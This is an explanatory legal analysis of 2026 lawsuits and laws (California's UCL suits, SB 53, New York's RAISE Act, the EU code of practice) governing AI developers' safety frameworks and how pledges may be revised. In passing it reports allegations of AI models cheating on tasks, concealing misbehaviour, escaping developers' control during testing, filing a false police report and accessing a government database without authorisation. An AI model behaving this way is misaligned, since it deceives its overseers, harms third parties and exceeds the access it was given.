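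Attorney General Rob Bonta mainly accuses OpenAI of unsafe conduct. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes him as saying that nobody should "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". But he also calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes his allegation that the company has developed models that cheat on tasks, conceal their misbehaviour and attack third parties.

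One of the allegations fits the definition of a half-truth unusually well. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A reader told of 27 incidents will assume that this is roughly the full number. OpenAI might be able to show that the two figures cover different periods or define an incident differently. If it can't, the state can point to a measurable false impression, which is much easier to prove than a mistaken belief about how long a policy will last.

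OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. OpenAI may be able to use those reports to show that it is open now, but not that its earlier statements were complete.

Although the UCL uses the word "fraudulent," California needs to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, along with restitution and any profits from the practices. Small penalties can add up when a company has reached many people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 a violation, for how it marketed pelvic mesh implants.

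The reported claims don't depend on whether OpenAI could revise its Preparedness Framework. But if California wins, the judgment would help a regulator bring a claim that does, because it would show that a court is willing to treat a developer's safety statements as business practices that can deceive the public.

### A complaint that takes the warnings at face value

Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen and two other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* invokes the same statute as California's suit but uses the companies' statements very differently.

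In their introduction, the plaintiffs treat the developers' warnings about AI as true. They cite the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a 25 per cent chance that things will go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity. They add that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent the harm and no reliable way to control their systems. The plaintiffs also list incidents involving more than one developer's models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database.

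This theory rests on unsafe conduct, so it doesn't require any company to have hidden anything and would work equally well against a developer that had never made a pledge. The plaintiffs quote Anthropic's amended prospectus, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That disclosure protects Anthropic from investors who say it misled them, but it also gives these plaintiffs evidence that the company knew about the danger.

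The four organisations may have trouble showing that they can sue, because private plaintiffs under the UCL must have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time and other resources to countering the practice it complains of. The plaintiffs would need to show that they diverted resources in a similar way. A defendant in a California civil case usually has 30 days to respond after the plaintiff serves the complaint, so the developers did not have to answer by early December.

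### "Never promised" fixed usage

The dispute closest in form to an argument about revisability is about subscription plans. Anthropic sells two versions of its Claude Max plan, 5x and 20x. Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say* reports a proposed class action in which subscribers allege that Anthropic markets these plans as offering five and 20 times the usage of a lower tier when they provide far less. Anthropic has asked a federal judge in California to dismiss the case. Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reports the company's argument that the subscribers are ignoring what its promises actually state. The judge does not appear to have ruled.

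Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lower tier allows 40 messages in a session, so a subscriber to the 20x plan expects 800. If Anthropic cuts the lower tier to 20 messages and the higher one to 400, it has kept the ratio but halved what she gets. Anthropic could reasonably answer her complaint by saying it never promised a fixed rate. But if the lower tier stays at 40 and she gets only 300 messages, she has 7.5 times the usage and the number in the plan's name is false, which Anthropic's freedom to adjust its limits wouldn't excuse.

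Federal courts applying California law have developed a rule that bears on both this case and safety pledges. In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a shopper misled by the front of a packet needn't check the small print for the truth. In *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), the same court held that a company can rely on the back label to explain a front label that is merely ambiguous, in that case the words "Nature Fusion" on a shampoo, which the judges thought could mean several things.

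The outcome would then depend largely on how definite a court found the main claim. "20x" sounds more definite than "Nature Fusion". If a judge found "we commit to pause" ambiguous about how long the commitment would last, Anthropic could use the amendment procedure in its first policy to clarify the phrase.

The subscribers, like T-Mobile's customers, paid for what they say they were promised, so they could show a loss more easily than anyone complaining about a safety pledge could.

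### What California requires when a framework changes

The suits rely on general laws, but California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, deals directly with developers' safety frameworks. The law firm Jenner & Block calls it the first law in the country to regulate the developers of frontier models, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The law's main duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

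A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and who inside the company makes sure it follows its own rules. It must also explain how it approaches updating the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update. This requirement is the closest American law comes to a duty to disclose how revisable a safety pledge is. But a developer can probably satisfy it with a paragraph on procedure, because the law doesn't require the company to say which commitments it may drop or why.

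The developer must then follow the framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose that on July 1 it removes a promise to pause, and it publishes the change on July 31. It has met the deadline, but anyone who read its website on July 15 saw a promise that no longer applied. Anthropic's own rule is stricter, requiring a new version to be published by the day it takes effect.

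A developer can also limit how much of its safety policy these duties cover. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, and said the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would remain its voluntary policy. The company can therefore argue that the duties to follow the framework and justify material changes apply only to the compliance document. A reader who hears that California law now makes Anthropic follow its safety framework could easily take that to mean the better-known RSP.

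The law's ban on misleading statements is harder to avoid in this way. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The ban covers statements in the RSP, a blog post or an interview. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. An executive who told a reporter on July 15 that the company's framework still required a pause would break this rule, even if the deadline for publishing the change hadn't passed.

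SB 53's ban doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. A sincere developer can still be liable if it had no reasonable basis for what it said, so SB 53 is easier to break than the law of fraud but harder to break than ordinary consumer-protection law. A developer that had never considered whether its board could withdraw a pledge might well have acted in good faith, but a court could find it unreasonable to publish the pledge without checking.

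A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The UCL allows people to sue over business practices that break other laws, so private plaintiffs might try to use it to enforce SB 53 indirectly, but courts haven't settled whether they can.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026. OpenAI had classified its GPT-5.3-Codex model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model, and that OpenAI had released this one without them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work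 autonomously for long periods.

If OpenAI is right about what it meant, the framework required less than some careful readers thought. A company that has the final say on what its pledge means can weaken the pledge without amending it, so a duty to announce amendments would not apply. The attorney general does not appear to have sought penalties under SB 53 over this episode or any other. The reported claims in the November suit against OpenAI were brought under the UCL, which is older and broader.

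### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then rewrote it to follow SB 53 closely. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Its rules on framework changes are nearly the same as California's, but it gives companies less time to report serious incidents (72 hours instead of 15 days) and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

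The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on frameworks.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
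| What the framework must disclose about revision | How the developer approaches updates, and any criteria that trigger them | As in California | The process for updating it |
| What the developer must explain after a change | Its justification for a material modification | As in California | How and why it changed the framework, with a version number and date |
| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days after confirming the update |
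| Who receives the notice | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where needed to address the risks |
| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | The European Commission, through the AI Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

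The European code gives a regulator more information, and sooner, but ordinary readers may learn less than they would in California. A signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework, while the public may see only a summary. The AI Act also allows fines for giving the Commission misleading information in reply to a request. A misled customer would have to rely on the EU's general law against unfair commercial practices.

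### What notice of a change leaves open

All three sets of rules would make it hard for a large developer to secretly replace a promise to pause. They do less for a customer who chose the developer months earlier because of that promise. She will learn that the promise has changed and why, but the notice doesn't establish whether the original wording misled her.

A developer that followed SB 53's procedure exactly might argue that it can't have deceived anyone. California's supreme court recognised a defence of this kind in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), when it held that plaintiffs can't use the UCL to attack conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted. But SB 53 only permits a developer to amend its framework, not to describe it misleadingly beforehand, so the defence should cover the July amendment and not the January pledge.

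The law may still make future claims harder by changing what readers expect. Anyone familiar with SB 53 knows that developers must review their frameworks every year and may modify them. A specialist who reads a new pledge in 2027 will therefore struggle to say that she didn't expect changes, unless the developer described only minor reasons for updating it.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements almost certainly doesn't cover the 2023 Anthropic pledge that started the argument, because California courts generally presume that a new law doesn't apply to earlier conduct. Version 2.2 of the RSP is a closer case because it was still Anthropic's current policy for nearly eight weeks after the law took effect. Its summary described an unconditional commitment while staff were working on the version that would remove that commitment.

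The attorney general would first have to persuade a court that leaving an existing document online counts as making a statement. Anthropic would then argue that it acted reasonably, since its board approved the new policy only shortly before publication and the footnote on page thirteen disclosed the condition about rivals. Those are respectable arguments, but the company would have to defend the summary as it stood in January 2026, so its prompt and detailed explanation in February wouldn't settle the matter.

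A developer can use SB 53 to offer more certainty about its pledges. If it promises in its compliance framework to give 90 days' notice before weakening a pledge, the state can enforce that promise, because the law requires the developer to follow its framework. The notice period would also have to cover changes to the notice clause itself, or the board could delete the clause and the pledge on the same day.
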